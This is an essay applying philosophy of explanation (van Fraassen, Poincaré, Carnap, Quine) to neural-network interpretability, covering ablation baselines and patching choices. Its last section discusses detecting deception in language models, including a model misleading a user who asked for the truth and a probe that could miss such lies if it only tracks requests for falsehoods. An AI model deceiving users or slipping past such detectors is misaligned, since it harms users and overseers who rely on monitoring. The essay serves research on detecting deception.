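The head that raises the scores of both names does not help explain why the network predicted "Mary" rather than "John", but it matters most for explaining why the network predicted "Mary" rather than "the". Both rows describe the same network, and neither is more correct.

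Van Fraassen also discusses a fatal car crash. A doctor blames bleeding, a lawyer blames the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder blames the brakes, and a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the corner. The planner takes the brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. It can be true both that better brakes would have prevented the crash and that lower shrubs would have.

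Van Fraassen rejects the idea that an all-knowing being would have the complete explanation, of which humans grasp only parts. He argues that a being without interests would never ask a why-question, and one with interests would ask questions that depend on context, as ours do. It would have all the information needed to answer them, but that information would not itself be an explanation. On this view, the full arithmetic trace of GPT-2 small is a source of explanations rather than the best explanation.

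In van Fraassen's theory, a good answer should favour the topic over its rivals, but it need not make the topic more likely. Suppose the topic is one of ten outcomes that each have a probability of 9.9%, and another 990 outcomes share the remaining 1%. An answer might lower the topic's probability to 9% and spread the other 91% evenly over the other 999 outcomes. The topic is now slightly less likely, but it is about 100 times as likely as any rival. Van Fraassen was less confident about this part of his theory, and he let context determine which background knowledge to use in calculating the probabilities.

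### Whether anything can explain anything

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this theory puts no limits on R. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of "astral influence". A true description of the planets' positions would then count as an explanation. For any two true statements, we could invent a relation that lets one explain the other.

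Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did limit R. He required an explanatory factor to be scientifically relevant before context could select it. Astrology is not an accepted science, so he would reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon think this reply commits van Fraassen to an unwelcome conclusion, that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe. Lloyd and Anderson answer that he can treat the context as including whichever relations people justifiably accept as objective.

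The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out a problem with this reply. If a scientific explanation is whatever current science approves as one, the theory offers little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. This is common in interpretability, where two researchers can agree that a probe finds the repeated name in a layer's activations but disagree about whether this helps explain the output.

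A pragmatist can fill the gap by choosing a causal relation for R. For example, A might count as relevant only if changing A would change which name gets the higher score. People choose this relation because they want to predict and control networks, but the network determines which components satisfy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates two ways interests could affect explanation. They could affect what people want explained, which realists can easily accept. Or they could affect whether A explains P even after everyone agrees on what P is and what it contrasts with. Only this stronger claim threatens realism, and van Fraassen seems to make it. He tells a story in which the length of a tower's shadow explains the tower's height, although we would normally explain the shadow by the height. His critics reply that the builder's desire for a shadow of that length explains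 the height, not the shadow itself.

The same reply works for networks. A head that suppresses "John" has its weights because similar outputs reduced the error during training. The output it helps produce now had no effect on those weights, so that output doesn't explain the head, even if we might say that the head suppresses "John" because this produces the right answer.

Salmon hoped to combine the two approaches by using Peter Railton's idea of an "ideal explanatory text", a complete account of everything relevant to why something happened. An ordinary explanation is good to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about this text. The text would be objective, and context would decide which part of it someone needs. Lloyd and Anderson argue that the same explanations would be acceptable in practice under this combined theory and van Fraassen's, so we can't use scientific practice to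 determine which theory is right. Railton's idea suits neural networks unusually well because researchers can inspect the whole computation and work out the result of any intervention they specify.

### Which effects count as functions

Interests may also influence mechanistic explanations when we assign functions to parts. Carl Craver defends a perspectival view of functions in *Functions and Mechanisms*. A heart pumps blood, makes a sound and gives off heat. We call pumping its function because we want to explain how blood circulates. According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, Craver holds that the heart contains only causal relations and that investigators decide which of its effects count as functions.

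Some descriptions of the heart are still better than others. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood, so he concluded that the wall down its middle was a filter that let some material through. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump and correctly identified what its muscles do. Galen's perspective influenced what he looked for, but it had no effect on the wall itself, which isn't porous.

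Functions also determine what counts as a malfunction. When GPT-2 small doesn't produce the expected name, we can call this a failure of the name circuit only if the circuit is supposed to complete the task on that prompt. A realist could appeal to training for a standard that doesn't depend on the researcher, since training selected weights that reduced prediction errors. But researchers defined the name task, and training didn't optimize for it separately.

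*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver can't consistently treat functions as perspectival and levels of mechanism as objective. We can't say what the parts of a mechanism are without knowing what the whole does. If we change the function, we may have to divide the same object differently, and the new parts may not fit inside the old ones. The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect each other through electric fields. This mechanism cuts across the levels in the usual account of how neurons signal through synapses.

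Similar cases could occur in networks. One behaviour might depend on a whole attention head, while another depends on a few directions in that head's output together with a few from another head. Neither grouping would be a finer version of the other. A realist could still say that both groupings describe real causal relations, but would have to give up the idea that the network has a single hierarchy of parts.

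Coelho Mollo also says in *Against computational perspectivalism* that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. So someone can reject perspectivalism about computation and still accept that we need to choose what to explain before we can identify its mechanism.

### Convention in the strict sense

A choice between explanations is conventional only if the options are equally adequate and nothing in the network favours one of them. Nothing described so far makes an explanation conventional in this sense. The doctor and the carriage-builder give different information about the crash, and each has a reason to want it.

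Poincaré gave a famous example of such a choice. Imagine a flat, circular world of radius R that gets colder towards its edge, where everything shrinks as it cools. At distance r from the centre, an object's length is

length at the centre × (1 − r²/R²)

A ruler shrinks to 75% of its original length halfway to the edge, and to 19% at 90% of the way. The inhabitants shrink too, so they don't notice, and their steps get so short that they never reach the edge. They conclude that their world is infinite. If light also bends in the right way, their measurements fit a non-Euclidean geometry.

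Poincaré imagined a world that we can describe as either flat with shrinking rulers or curved with rigid ones. Both descriptions predict the same result for every measurement, so he thought people should choose whichever is more convenient. The choice of coordinates for a network's residual stream is similar.

The choice of an algorithm isn't conventional if its alignment map works on familiar sentences but fails on new ones. Someone can keep a favourite algorithm by making the map more complicated, much as a physicist can keep Euclidean geometry by complicating the physics. But Poincaré's two descriptions agree about everything one could observe, whereas the more complicated map may fail on new sentences.

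Rudolf Carnap applied a related idea to language in 1950. "Is there a prime number between 10 and 12?" has a definite answer within the language of arithmetic, but in Carnap's view "Do numbers really exist?" has one only if it means "Should we use the language of numbers?" That is a practical question, and the answer depends on how useful the language is.

When people ask whether an item in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary is real, they usually want to know whether the network uses it, and interventions can provide evidence about that. A follower of Carnap might instead take them to be asking whether to adopt the dictionary. On this view, once we have adopted it, we can find out whether its item for "make sure" is active on a sentence. Carnap's approach is more plausible for two dictionaries that do equally well on every test.

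W. V. Quine denied that a sharp line separates what is true by convention from what is true because of the facts. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that we test our beliefs together rather than one at a time. If a prediction fails, we can give up any of the beliefs behind it, including ones we first adopted as definitions. Suppose researchers define a "name-mover" as a head that raises the right name's score by at least 1, then discover that heads fall into two clear groups, which raise it by about 0.2 and about 0.8. They would probably change the definition, although it began as a convention.

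Quine's argument makes it hard to prove that a choice will always be conventional, but we can still tell clear cases apart. Simple algebra shows that the scale of a ReLU neuron is free, and it is hard to imagine an experiment on the network's outputs that would favour one scale. By contrast, the cutoff for name-movers was open to revision from the start. For any supposed convention, we can therefore ask what evidence would lead us to abandon it.

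### Fixing the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the best explanation as the one with the lowest average error, once someone has chosen the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure. Several standard tests already have this form, although researchers don't usually describe them this way.

| Test | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
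| Accuracy of a linear probe | Which inputs have a certain property? | Linear functions of the activations | Wrong classifications |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | What is the output when we ablate everything outside the circuit? | Subsets of the network | Difference between the circuit's and the network's probabilities |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) | What is the output after we swap in a value from another input? | Ways of aligning an algorithm with the network | Wrong outputs |

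Once researchers have made these choices, the network determines the size of each explanation's error. Two explanations may still tie, as in the example with two redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of tied explanations instead of picking one. Researchers can narrow the class of admissible explanations if the tied ones are too flexible, but richer interventions work better if several pathways can each produce the output.

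Someone could ensure that a favourite explanation ranks first by considering no others, but a high remaining error would still show that the explanation is poor.

How much does the choice of questions affect the result? Suppose explanation F is always right about ordinary inputs but wrong about 40% of interventions, while G is wrong about 10% of each. If a share p of the questions concerns interventions, the average errors are

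L(F) = 0.4p
L(G) = 0.1

F is better if p is below 25%, and G is better if it is above 25%. The network doesn't determine p. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary outputs can choose a low p, while someone who wants to edit the network can choose a high one.

A third explanation, H, is always right about ordinary inputs and wrong about only 5% of interventions. H beats G whatever p is, and it beats F unless p is zero, when they tie. Its advantage hardly depends on which questions people care about, so H has a much stronger claim to be privileged than F or G.

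One might compare this relativity to that of velocity. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. We cannot fully answer how fast the passenger is moving until we choose a frame of reference, but the answer is then objective.

The comparison shows that a claim can be relative to something without being subjective. But the choice of question matters more than the choice of frame. If we know the train's speed, we can convert either answer into the other by adding or subtracting 30, so we lose no information by choosing one frame. No similar formula turns the best explanation of ordinary outputs into the best explanation of interventions. Different questions give us different information, so the choice between them isn't a convention.

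This middle position is also limited, because almost any ranking is objective once we fix a standard. For example, we can objectively rank explanations by how few words they contain. A realist who wants more can look for explanations like H that still rank above their rivals when the questions change. Where no such explanation exists, the best explanation depends on what people want to know.

### How contrasts and baselines change the result

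Details of an experiment can change which parts of a network seem important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, who compared several ways of doing activation patching. To create a contrast with the original input, researchers can add random noise to the network's representation of a key word or replace the word with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods sometimes identified different components.

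The measure of success also mattered. Some heads lower the score of the right name. If the contrast input already makes that name's probability almost zero, restoring one of these heads can't lower the probability much further, so the head seems to have no effect. Comparing the two names' scores avoids this problem.

Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that scores for a circuit's faithfulness were very sensitive to how researchers ablated the rest of the network. They concluded that these scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. The exhaustive tests of small groups of neurons were also sensitive to the ablation method.

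A simple network shows why this can happen. One component, K, always outputs 5. Another, S, outputs 1 if the right name is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". The network answers "Mary" if K + S is greater than 5.

If we set K to zero, the network always answers "John", so K seems essential. If we replace K with its average value, nothing changes, so K seems irrelevant. These results are compatible because the network needs K to do the task, even though K carries no information about which name is right. A researcher who wants to delete components should care about the first result, while one who wants to trace information about names should care about the second.

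Sometimes, however, setting a component to zero gives a result that depends on notation. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier positions, with weights aᵢ that add up to 1. If every value includes the same constant b, the output is

Σ aᵢ(vᵢ + b) = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b

We can remove the constant b from the head and add its effect to another constant in the same layer without changing the layer's output for any input. But setting the head's output to zero removes the effect of b from the original network and leaves it in the rewritten one, so the head may seem important in one version and unimportant in the other. Replacing the head's output with its average gives the same result in both. In general, if rewriting a network in an equivalent form changes the result of a test, the result depends partly on the notation.

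The choices that interpreters make therefore depend on purpose, convention and the network to different degrees:

| Choice | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Purpose. A network does many things, and people care about some more than others. |
| Range of inputs | Purpose sets the range. The network determines whether one mechanism works across it. |
| Contrast prompt | Purpose. Different contrasts reveal different steps of the computation. |
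| Ablation baseline | Purpose, if the baseline matches a question. Using zero is partly conventional if the result depends on where the network stores a constant. |
| Level of description | Purpose. The network determines how accurate a description at that level can be. |
| Class of alignment maps | The network gives reasons to prefer maps it could easily compute itself. The exact cutoff is partly conventional. |
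| Tolerance for error | Purpose, if we know what errors cost. Otherwise, the exact number is often a convention. |

A narrow range of inputs can also hide a real difference between explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that identifies concepts by comparing texts in which they change. If sentiment and topic always change together in those texts, the method can't separate them. For example, if every positive review is about food and every negative one is about films, a direction might represent either sentiment or topic. Testing the direction on a negative restaurant review could show which label is right, so the choice between them isn't just a convention.

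Williams and colleagues would let the level of description depend on researchers' aims, but this doesn't mean researchers can choose which explanation at that level is correct.

### The pragmatic turn and claims about deception

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and toward what it called "pragmatic interpretability". The team would start from a problem that matters for AI safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whichever method worked best on that task. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, especially on data unlike the training examples.

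This approach has an advantage over arguing about which features are real, because people have little reason to rely on an explanation that doesn't help with any task. But a good score can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from networks that lack the relevant mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Twenty copies can be enough for a basic test, because if the copies and the real network were all equally likely to get the highest score, the real one would come first only one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time.

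Realists also worry that two explanations can agree on every test so far and still differ on new inputs. Researchers who disagree about whether a language model is deceptive may partly be disagreeing about words, since one group might count misleading omissions as deception while another counts only false statements. Williams and colleagues also ask what mental states a model would need to lie. We will say that a model deceives someone if it aims to make them believe something it represents as false.

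The researchers find a direction that is active in 500 conversations where the user asks the model to lie and it does, and inactive in 500 where the user asks for the truth and gets it. The direction might represent an aim to mislead, or only the user's request for a falsehood. Both explanations fit all 1,000 conversations but make different predictions about other cases.

| Conversation | If the direction represents an aim to mislead | If it represents a request for a falsehood |
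|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a lie, and the model lies | Active | Active |
| The user asks for the truth, and the model tells it | Inactive | Inactive |
| The user asks for the truth, and the model tries to mislead them | Active | Inactive |
| The user asks for a lie, and the model refuses and tells the truth | Inactive | Active |

The two explanations made different predictions about the third and fourth cases before anyone tested those cases, so the choice between the explanations was never a matter of convention. The evidence did not settle which explanation was right. If the researchers treated the choice as a convention, they might use the direction as a lie detector, which would miss the lies that worry people most if the direction actually represented requests.

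A pragmatist can accept all of this and add the missing cases to the test. Nothing about pragmatism requires people to care only about the data they already have. The purpose of the detector also helps decide how cautious it should be. If missing a deceptive answer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of deception is above 1%:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 99)

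Realistic examples of a model misleading people on its own initiative are harder to find, because researchers may not know when this is happening. They can train a model to deceive people and test the detector on it. But success on that model is good evidence about another model only if the relevant parts of the two work similarly. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the pragmatic turn. Causal analysis can help researchers work out when success on a stand-in task should carry over to the real one.

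A pragmatist who wants to detect deception in new situations needs some true claims about mechanisms, but not necessarily a complete account of the network. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention, a realist has no safety reason to choose between them, because any detector would work equally well whichever one was correct.
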